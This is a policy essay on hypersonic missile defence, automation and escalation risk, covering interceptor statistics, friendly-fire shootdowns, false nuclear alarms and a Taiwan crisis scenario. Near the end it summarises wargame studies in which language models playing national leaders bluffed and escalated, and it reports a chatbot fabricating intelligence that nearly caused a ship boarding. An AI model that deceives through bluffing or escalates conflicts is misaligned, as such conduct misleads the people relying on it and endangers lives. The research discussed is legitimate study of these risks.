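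Missile fire also fell sharply in 2026. The United Arab Emirates reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days of the attacks, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three, according to Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026). The defences therefore owe much of their success to the bombing of launchers, which would be much harder to repeat against China or Russia.

The figure for 2026 is a Times of Israel count, cited in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026). It fits the damage, as at least 16 missiles with single warheads and roughly 50 with cluster warheads got through. The cluster warheads released their bomblets so high that the lower layers of the defence faced dozens of targets per missile instead of one. Even so, the attacks killed 24 civilians in Israel, 22 of them outside bomb shelters.

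These results are impressive, but the share of missiles that a defence stops is different from p. If Israel fired two interceptors at each missile and stopped 90 per cent, the p of each interceptor would be only 0.68, assuming independent misses. Some missiles also do no damage without being intercepted, because they break up on their own or because defenders ignore those heading for the desert or the sea. Lamb estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted about 60 to 80 per cent of Iran's medium-range missiles. Success rates also leave out friendly aircraft shot down by mistake, as happened over Kuwait.

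A defence that stops 90 per cent of missiles is very good against conventional warheads, but it would be a poor defence against nuclear ones because its chance of stopping ten out of ten is 35 per cent. Intercontinental warheads are also more than twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired at Israel, so a high success rate against Iran's missiles is weak evidence that a defence could protect the United States.

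### How many interceptors are left

THAAD and SM-3 interceptors take years to replace. FPRI estimates that the 12-day war in 2025 used about a quarter of all the THAAD interceptors the United States had bought since 2010, and a quarter to a third of its SM-3 stock. The Pentagon planned to buy only 37 THAAD interceptors in the 2026 budget year.

These counts rely partly on what officials told the Wall Street Journal. Videos from Amman confirm fewer interceptors for 2025, at least 39 THAAD and 34 of Israel's long-range Arrow-3, according to an earlier post on Arms Control Wonk. The real number must be higher because the photographer missed some of the attacks.

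The 2026 war used more interceptors. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that after a ceasefire ended and fighting resumed, the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 for THAAD. At two interceptors per missile, the THAAD stock is enough for about 125 missiles. Israel estimated during the war that Iran still had about 1,000 medium-range missiles, and China has 500 missiles that can reach the American base on Guam.

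Other systems would intercept some of the missiles, but the Gulf states have used theirs heavily too. Assuming 2.5 interceptors per missile, Missile Matters estimates that defenders fired about 410 at the 165 missiles aimed at the Emirates in the first two days. At that rate, the Emirates would have run very short of interceptors within about a week.

Better software could make a limited stock of interceptors last longer. According to Breaking Defense, long-range interceptors should be fired only at warheads heading for something worth protecting. Identifying these warheads takes longer when many objects are in the air, and defenders who cannot do it in time fire more interceptors than they need to.

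Many of Iran's medium-range missiles steer during their final descent, which makes their point of impact hard to predict. Iran also made interception harder by striking an early-warning radar in Qatar and at least one THAAD radar in Jordan. AI can combine data from the remaining sensors, but it cannot replace the measurements that a destroyed radar would have supplied.

### Why one shot from space needs hundreds of satellites

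In Michael's podcast example, the United States hits the missile from space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes the Congressional Budget Office, which assumes the interceptors orbit about 300 to 500 km up. At that height a satellite circles the Earth in about an hour and a half while the Earth turns beneath it, so most interceptors are out of range of the missile at any moment.

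Engineers call the number that must be in orbit for each one within reach the absentee ratio. Stein and colleagues calculate it from the distance an interceptor can cover before the missile's rocket burns out. An interceptor with speed v and t seconds to fly can reach anything within a circle of radius vt. The satellites are spread over a band of the Earth's surface between latitude L in the north and the same latitude in the south. Dividing the area of the band by the area of the circle gives a simplified version of their formula:

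absentee ratio ≈ 4R² sin L / (vt)²

R is the Earth's radius. The missiles in China's northern silos may burn for 190 seconds. If the defence needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 160 seconds before the missile burns out, and at 4 km/s it can cover 640 km in that time. With L at 43 degrees, just north of those silos, the ratio is about 270.

A defender would therefore need about 2,700 interceptors to take one shot at each of ten missiles launched together from one place, and 5,400 to take two. China's densest silo field has 110 silos, and one shot at each of its missiles would take nearly 30,000 interceptors.

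The time is squared in the formula, so a fast-burning rocket raises the ratio sharply. For a 100-second burn, the ratio is about 1,400. Stein and colleagues calculate that four such missiles in North Korea, which may not yet be able to build them, would require more than 5,000 interceptors. A regional glider's booster burns for only about 90 seconds, which gives a ratio of about 1,900.

Automation helps by shortening the time before release. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the ratio from about 330 to 230 for the 190-second rocket, and from about 2,280 to 960 for the 100-second one. Giving a person that extra half minute to think could require thousands more satellites. But Stein and colleagues warn that 15 seconds leaves practically no time for a decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

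The formula favours the defence because it leaves out the time the interceptor needs to reach full speed. A hit may also leave the warhead intact, and it could then fall short of its target and explode in a country along the way.

Published estimates of the total number of interceptors vary widely. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculates that about 1,900 would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth (Scoles, 2026, *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work*). Lamb's estimates are much higher.

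| Estimate | Attack | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | One missile from anywhere, two interceptors in reach on average | About 1,900 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together | 7,800 |
| Stein and colleagues | Four fast-burning North Korean missiles, one shot each | More than 5,000 |
| Lamb | One solid-fuel missile from anywhere, at least one interceptor in reach | About 6,000 |
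| Lamb | Ten solid-fuel missiles from about the same area, one shot each | About 60,000 |

Much of the gap between the two estimates for ten missiles probably comes from how much time each allows before firing. Lamb's timeline allows 75 seconds to detect the missile, compute its path and confirm that it is attacking. The Congressional Budget Office does not state its figure, but Stein and colleagues infer that it used about 15 seconds. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, has also cautioned that the office had to assume the number and types of interceptor.

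The satellites would need regular replacement in both cases, because air resistance pulls them down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Lamb also assumes for these estimates that every interceptor works. Three shots at each of the ten missiles would raise the total to 180,000.

### What defences have shown against gliders

None of the weapons in the Ukrainian and Iranian combat records was a confirmed glide vehicle. The Kinzhal and Iran's manoeuvring warheads follow ballistic paths until their final descent, and the Tsirkon is a cruise missile. Iran has unveiled the Fattah-2, a missile it says carries a glider, but neither FPRI nor Breaking Defense reports its use in these wars.

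Tests have come somewhat closer. In a simulated engagement in March 2025, an American destroyer off Hawaii detected and tracked a real manoeuvring hypersonic target (Missile Defense Agency, *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense*, 2025), but it did not fire an SM-6 at the target (TWZ, *SM-6 Missile Closer To Proving Hypersonic Weapon Intercept Capability*). The target's design is secret (The Aviationist, *MDA, U.S. Navy Track Hypersonic Weapon with Aegis System*, 2025), so outsiders cannot judge how closely it resembled a Russian or Chinese glider.

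The agency planned to follow this with a live interception test, FTM-43, according to ExecutiveGov's *MDA Plans Live Hypersonic Missile Defense Demo*. In 2024 an SM-6 had hit a medium-range ballistic missile in its final descent. That provided useful experience, but such a missile is a more predictable target than a hypersonic weapon.

The simulated engagement tested detection, tracking and the calculation of a shot, the tasks where better software helps most. It could not show whether a real interceptor would keep up with a glider that was turning hard. Without results from live shots, the leakage formula has no measured p for gliders, only calculations such as Wright and Tracy's.

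## How automated defences can cause escalation by mistake

Emil Michael's fourth premise is that a mistaken shot does little harm, because it happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon. That is true if the defence hits the wrong object in a real attack. A defence that fires at a decoy balloon instead of the warhead beside it wastes an interceptor, and perhaps its only chance at the warhead, but it doesn't hurt or provoke anyone who wasn't already attacking.

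The premise fails when the target is not part of an attack. An interceptor can also destroy an aircraft, a satellite or a rocket carrying a satellite. Even an interceptor correctly fired at an incoming weapon can cause escalation if a rival mistakes the interceptor for an attacking missile.

### What a mistaken shot could hit

Airliners do not fly at Mach 5 or at an altitude of 30 km, so software that may fire only at objects that fast and that high should not endanger passengers, provided that the track on the screen belongs to a real object. But many batteries that might engage a hypersonic missile also defend against drones and cruise missiles, which fly at the speeds and heights of ordinary aircraft.

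Space launches are a harder problem for a defence that attacks missiles in the boost phase, because for the first minute or two a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like one carrying a warhead. China made more than 60 orbital launches in 2024, some with astronauts aboard. At 60 a year, it would make 1,200 in 20 years. If automatic firing were always on and the software had a 99.9 per cent chance of correctly identifying each launch as peaceful, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. If officials switched on automatic firing only 5 per cent of the time, about 60 launches would fall within those periods and the chance would drop to 6 per cent. Checking launches against the other country's announcements would reduce it further.

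Satellites already in orbit are easier to avoid, because their paths are predictable and several organisations publish catalogues of them. But interceptors can hit them, as the US Navy showed in 2008 when it used an SM-3 to destroy a failing American spy satellite. Hitting a rival's satellite by mistake would scatter debris, and if the satellite watched for missile launches, its owner might think a nuclear attack was about to follow.

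Finally, an interceptor can look like an attack. The American ground-based interceptor uses a three-stage rocket, and one fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile might fly towards the Russian Far East. Nobody is known to have mistaken an interceptor for a nuclear missile, and a few rockets launched during a North Korean attack would not look like a typical first strike. But in January 1995 Russian warning crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, launched to study the northern lights, and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin before the rocket fell into the sea. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not received the message.

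### Aircraft shot down by mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked the Airbus automatically, and its recordings show that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, came to believe it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. One sailor had picked up a military code, which, according to the Navy's inquiry, had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

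The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's readiness to interpret what it saw as the attack it expected. Some later analysts also blame the design of Aegis, which had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft descending elsewhere. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on the wrong aircraft. In either case, the computer's data on the airliner were correct, and a person authorised the missiles.

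After computer errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three people flying them. The software classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they thought was self-defence. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), inquiries found that the Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and that the American crew lacked training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the accident.

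Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that people kept the final decision in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their radar systems. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) gives a more troubling account of the second case. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the officer did not know that the order to ready the launchers was the last human decision before the battery fired.

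A much less automated system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit fired two short-range missiles at the Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident report says that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign its radar, so every direction on the display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be flying towards the city. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without the required permission. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

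This account comes from the government whose forces fired the missiles, so it deserves some suspicion. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but said Iran had not properly explained what went wrong or why it had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when it expected retaliation.

### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Many people took this to mean a Patriot battery. Three days later, New Lines Magazine connected the losses to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and said the consensus pointed to a Patriot missile.

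By then other reports were pointing to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, including one in The Wall Street Journal on 3 March. The defence news site The War Zone, writing about the Journal's report, noted that the damage to one of the downed jets fitted a shot from the air. A former fighter pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* thought heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had hit the jets from behind, which would help explain why everyone survived. The Kuwaiti pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*.

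The report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three American F-15Es remains uncorroborated, according to Binnie (2026) in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. In June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5s, and that the confusion had led a Kuwaiti jet to fire on the Americans. Public information had still not fully explained the misidentification by late September, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause.

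Present evidence does not justify counting this as a failure of automation. If a pilot misidentified the jets, that was a human error of the kind that advocates of automation hope to prevent. A faulty computer warning might still have misled the pilot, but none of these reports contains evidence of one.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning systems have also raised false alarms, and on the best-known occasions people caught the mistake in time. On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Displays at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed the same attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on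 board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and after about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983. Its new Oko satellites reported the launch of five American intercontinental missiles, apparently because they had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide what to tell the Soviet leadership. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system gave the alarm its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even, had "a funny feeling" in his gut, and reported a malfunction.

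Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the display made the mistake harder to catch. The satellites had detected a flash of light, but the screen presented the computer's interpretation of it as fact. If the screen had displayed "flash" instead, Petrov would have had more work to do, but he would have had a better idea of what the satellites had detected.

The computer was not authorised to launch anything in either case. The officers in 1979 also had several minutes to check the alarm against separate sensors. An operator supervising an automatic interceptor may have neither the time nor a second source for such a check.

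### How far to believe an alarm

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly raises an alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events, such as a test launch or a flash of sunlight, and that one in 10,000 of the events it examines is a real attack. Out of a million events, 100 are attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, but the system raises an alarm for about 1,000 of them. Only about 9 per cent of the roughly 1,100 alarms are therefore real.

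The general formula is Bayes's theorem:

P(attack | alarm) = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the probability, before the alarm goes off, that an event is an attack. In a crisis, people may come to believe that one event in 100 is an attack, so that p is 0.01. The same alarm then appears 91 per cent likely to indicate a real attack.

They could be right, since attacks are more likely in a crisis. But if they have overestimated the danger and the true figure is still one in 10,000, they will believe an alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven. The crews of the Vincennes and the Iranian launcher both expected an attack and interpreted an ambiguous aircraft as a threat.

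A crisis can also make the equipment less accurate. Jamming, diverted aircraft and debris from earlier interceptions produce unusual signals. If the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, an alarm has only a 50 per cent chance of being real, even when one event in 100 is an attack.

Engineers can make a warning system miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they fear that a surprise strike could destroy their nuclear forces. Making a system more sensitive might raise its detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent. In quiet times, with one real attack in 10,000 events, about 1 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, down from about 9 per cent.

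A second sensor helps far more. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, an alarm from both is 99 per cent likely to be real, even when the prior chance of an attack is one in 10,000. But two satellites looking at the same sunlit cloud are not independent, and neither are two displays fed by the same training tape. In 1979 several command centres showed the same attack because they were all receiving the same false data.

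### Why people go along with the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite other evidence that it is wrong. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments with an automated aid that was very good but not perfect. People using it missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed its advice when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger. Army researchers found the same habit among the Patriot crews of 2003, who had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Army has since trained crews on similar scenarios.

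People can also trust an algorithm too little. After seeing it make an error, they lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person, and may then ignore it when it is right. The false-alarm calculation suggests how one system could produce both too little trust and too much. A crew that gets ten false alarms for every real one will learn to dismiss alarms. If an exercise or a war then brings many correct alarms in a row, the crew will learn to stop checking them.

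To veto a shot sensibly, a supervising operator needs information that the software lacks. An officer who phones another radar site, or who knows that a civilian flight is running late, has a reason to overrule the computer. But an officer with 10 seconds to judge a symbol that the computer has already labelled as a missile can only guess whether the label is right. The officer is also under pressure to allow the shot, because stopping a shot at a real missile could get the officer and everyone else at the base killed.

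This makes a veto of a few seconds a formality in most cases. The operator might still catch a glaring error, such as a track that appears in the middle of the defender's own airfield. A better check requires more time, but more time doesn't guarantee a better check. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes and a system displaying the right altitude, and officers on a nearby American frigate had judged that the aircraft was no threat. So regulations or contracts that require a human in the loop achieve little unless they also specify what that person must be able to check.

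### Two automated systems facing each other

If two countries' automatic systems reacted to each other, a conflict could escalate too quickly for political leaders to intervene. Suppose countries A and B are in a crisis and have both allowed their defences to fire without approval. A's software misidentifies one of B's drones as a missile and shoots it down. B's sensors detect A's interceptor, and B's software classifies it as an attack and fires at the battery that launched it. A's network loses contact with the battery, treats the loss as the start of a larger attack, and releases more weapons. If each reply takes 30 seconds, there will be 12 in the six minutes that officers needed in 1979 to work out that no attack was under way.

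The evidence for the links in this chain is uneven.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Both sides switch to automatic firing in a crisis | Plausible: General Guetlein has described "more and more automation" for Golden Dome as a threat accelerates |
| One side's system fires at a harmless object | Documented, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 |
| The other side mistakes the interceptor for an attack | Partly documented: Russian crews misread a research rocket in 1995, but there is no known case with an interceptor |
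| Software fires back at the battery | Conjecture, although a pilot has done it |
| The first side's software releases more weapons in reply | Conjecture |
| The fighting reaches nuclear forces before leaders understand it | Conjecture |

The fourth row covers an incident over Iraq in March 2003. Warning equipment on an American F-16 indicated that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to an American Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Both systems had wrongly identified friendly forces as hostile, but a person still fired the missile, and the exchange stopped there.

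Financial markets have come closer to the full chain. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another drove American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. Two hostile militaries have no equivalent of the exchange that could pause both sides' systems. Horowitz and colleagues call the underlying danger tight coupling, meaning that one action leads directly to the next with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in.

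Missile defences are less tightly coupled than trading programs because most interceptors can attack only things that fly. An interceptor that explodes over its owner's territory gives the other side's defences nothing to shoot at, so the chain stops. The chain continues only if a country connects its defences to weapons that strike launchers and radars on the ground, and lets software fire those weapons too. Such a connection is plausible, since Golden Dome's founding order calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Requiring a person to approve every strike on the ground would break the chain at its fourth link without slowing interceptions.

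### When software gives the advice

AI can contribute to escalation by giving people bad advice as well as by firing an interceptor by mistake. An early example was VRYAN, a Soviet KGB computer program meant to warn when the United States was close to gaining a decisive military advantage. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers tended to supply it with reports that fitted their leaders' fears. The program's output then reinforced those fears, and may have seemed more credible because it came as numbers.

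In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, because of a false intelligence report produced with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

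CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the episode "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since boarding a merchant ship is a serious provocation but some way short of war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. The error seems to have spread because the report looked like any other, so its readers had no reason to suspect that the evidence was weak. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of the same danger in nuclear decisions, where AI used anywhere in the chain might give leaders false confidence in their information. Officials had time to look again because intercepting a ship takes hours, but they would not have hours to intercept a missile.

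In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also tested five language models, all now long out of date, as leaders of fictional countries. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. Each action had a score, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one. Even when the game began without a conflict, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26, and in some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn.

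Nuclear strikes were rare among the models trained to be safe. They made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in the games that began peacefully, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without that training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. Rivera and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept and warn that they probably depend on the wording of the prompts. The researchers also gave the countries goals that sometimes conflicted.

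Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models, though better ones have since replaced these too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models often bluffed. They sometimes reduced the level of violence but never gave way or withdrew. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

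Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75 per cent of its timed games. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but a third of its timed ones. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the exact percentages mean little, but a reversal this large suggests that a model that is cautious in a test without a deadline may not stay cautious under time pressure.

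Payne also built accidents into the game. Sometimes the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew the change was unintended. The opponent saw an attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate, much as a government would after a mistaken interception.

Neither experiment tested a missile defence. A tracking filter does not reason about credibility or bluffing, and the Pentagon has not said that it plans to let a chatbot decide when to escalate. The results are relevant to officials who might ask a model for advice during a crisis, but even then the evidence is indirect, because a model playing a leader who is trying to win a game may behave differently from one that a worried official has asked for options.

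### The mistakes that automation could prevent

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that people cause many of these accidents. On the Vincennes, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. According to Janes, the Navy's inquiry blamed a lack of joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the carrier's group of ships. On 4 December 2026 an American pilot had to eject from an F-16 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

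The choice of targets on the ground is another example. After an American missile hit an Iranian school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, critics quickly blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people instead. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not share data. Software that connected the note to the target list might have prevented the strike.

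Horowitz and colleagues also expect some benefits for nuclear warning. Better automation could sort real threats from false ones, give leaders more time by processing data faster, and make unauthorised use less likely. They caution that many of these benefits are speculative. There are also no examples of a real surprise nuclear attack on which to train warning software.

The accidents suggest using software to block shots as well as to fire them. A program on the Vincennes could have blocked the launch, or at least sounded an alarm, because the target was climbing and sending a civilian code. A program in the Iranian launcher could have detected the error in the radar's heading by comparing it with a compass. Such checks take a fraction of a second, so they would fit within even Michael's 90 seconds, and they do not depend on a tired officer doubting the screen.

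These checks would also have drawbacks for the defence. An attacker could give a cruise missile a civilian code, and a crew facing a real attack would want a way to switch the check off. But a glider at Mach 10 can't be mistaken for an airliner, so the check could be strict for slow targets and much looser for fast ones. A false track at Mach 10, like the imaginary ballistic missile of 2003, would still pass the check unless the software also required a second, independent sensor to detect the target.

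## How hypersonic weapons and defences affect decisions in a crisis

Leaders could also start a nuclear war deliberately, with every sensor and computer working properly, because they thought waiting was more dangerous than firing. Hypersonic weapons can encourage that belief by making an attack hard to interpret, as can an opponent's missile defences, by making a country doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike.

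### What the target may not know

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three kinds of uncertainty in *Prompt Global Strike* (Acton, 2015), his testimony to Congress on American plans for long-range conventional missiles.

Warhead ambiguity is uncertainty about whether a missile is nuclear or conventional. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the Trident missiles on American submarines. Members of Congress worried that Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear one and retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon later dropped the plan. It turned to gliders, largely because a glider's path looks nothing like a ballistic missile's. Acton objects that Russia or China might never observe that path. Their satellites would detect the launch, but the glider would then fly too low for early-warning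 radars to detect it.

Analysts have long disagreed about the danger of mistaking conventional missiles for nuclear ones. According to *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), optimists say that Russia would have no reason to respond immediately to a few missiles, even if it thought they were nuclear, because a few could not destroy its arsenal. Pessimists fear that Russia would see them as the start of a larger attack. Acton thinks confusion before launch is probably more dangerous, because a mobile launcher may be visible for days or weeks. That gives the other side time to consider responses less extreme than a nuclear strike, which makes it more likely to act.

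In past crises, governments have both overlooked nuclear weapons and suspected them where there were none. In 1962 American intelligence spotted Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba and judged them all to be conventional, although the Soviet Union had also sent nuclear warheads for them. American planners therefore underestimated the defences an invasion would face. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which helped trigger an American nuclear alert.

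Destination ambiguity is uncertainty about where a missile will land. China or Russia might think that American gliders fired at North Korea were heading for them. The target can also be unclear within one country. A slide by Wilkening (2020) shows a single launch that might be aimed at Beijing, at a site for DF-21 missiles (which have nuclear and conventional versions) or at a site for DF-31s, which are nuclear missiles of intercontinental range. By Wright and Tracy's figures, a Mach 10 glider could fly towards one of two such sites 250 km apart and still turn towards the other until it was about 375 km away, a little over two minutes before impact.

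Better sensors would remove much of this danger. In *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, a 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, Sanchez finds that dangerous misunderstandings are highly plausible if a country cannot reliably detect and track gliders. If it can detect them near its leaders and nuclear forces, the risk may be very low in most cases, and the leading nuclear powers are well able to build that coverage. The exception is a glider flying at about Mach 15 or more, which leaders could still interpret as an attempt to kill them if they thought it might be nuclear.

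Target ambiguity is uncertainty about the purpose of a strike. It can persist after the missile lands, because what it hit may have served both conventional and nuclear forces.

### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

Acton calls this overlap entanglement. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives several examples. China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Some Chinese bases run both nuclear and conventional missile brigades. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also alert defences against conventional missiles. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that threats to shared command and warning systems matter more than weapons that are merely based near each other.

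Missile defence adds to the problem by giving an enemy in a conventional war a reason to attack early-warning satellites. The enemy has little reason to attack a satellite that only warns of nuclear attack, but if the satellite also directs interceptors, blinding it would help the enemy's conventional missiles get through. Hypersonic weapons have a similar effect, as Acton explains in *For Better or for Worse* (2019). Satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range glider, so if the United States deployed conventional gliders, it would have a new reason to attack Russian and Chinese early-warning satellites.

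Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, identifies three ways in which such attacks could lead to nuclear war:

- Crisis instability: a country fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces, and threatens to use them or does so.
- Misinterpreted warning: a country whose satellites or radars come under attack concludes that a nuclear strike is about to follow.
- The damage-limitation window: the United States plans, if a war turns nuclear, to destroy as many enemy weapons as it can and intercept the rest. If it were losing the sensors this requires, it might act before it was too late.

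Acton does not think the United States could disarm Russia or China, now or in the foreseeable future. The third danger arises because political leaders might not realise how badly an attempt would probably go.

Entanglement may also prevent wars, because an enemy that cannot attack conventional missiles without risking nuclear escalation may decide not to attack at all. Acton suspects that China may be exploiting this. If so, Beijing has a reason to keep its nuclear and conventional forces mixed, even though that might be dangerous during a war.

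### A crisis over Taiwan

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons. China moves its DF-26 launchers out of their garrisons. Most are there to threaten American aircraft carriers, but some may carry nuclear warheads, and American analysts cannot tell which. Acton warns in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that the United States might destroy part of China's nuclear force while attacking missiles it thought were conventional.

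The United States fires a dozen conventional gliders from about 2,500 km away. Some target the launchers and the others target a buried command post that directs China's anti-ship missiles. Chinese satellites detect the launches, which gives Chinese leaders less than 20 minutes to respond. Washington has said its gliders are conventional, but Chinese leaders cannot check. They also cannot rule out until the last few minutes that the gliders are heading for a DF-31 site or Beijing.

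When the gliders land without a nuclear explosion, Chinese leaders know what they were carrying and where they were going. But China's nuclear missiles and its anti-ship missiles reportedly share a command system. The Americans meant the strike to protect their carriers, while Chinese leaders see damage to the network that controls their nuclear weapons and wonder whether those weapons are next. They send their nuclear launchers into the countryside to hide. American satellites detect the movement, and officials in Washington have to decide whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them.

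The crisis could stop at any of these points. A dozen conventional gliders could not disarm China, and China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Acton and colleagues report that almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, though foreign experts are more sceptical. No war has followed this course, so any estimate of its probability would be a guess. The opening moves are the most believable part, since all three powers appear to plan conventional attacks on entangled targets. AI could help Beijing work out sooner where the gliders were going, but it could not establish why the Americans had chosen that command post.

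### How a leaky shield can threaten retaliation

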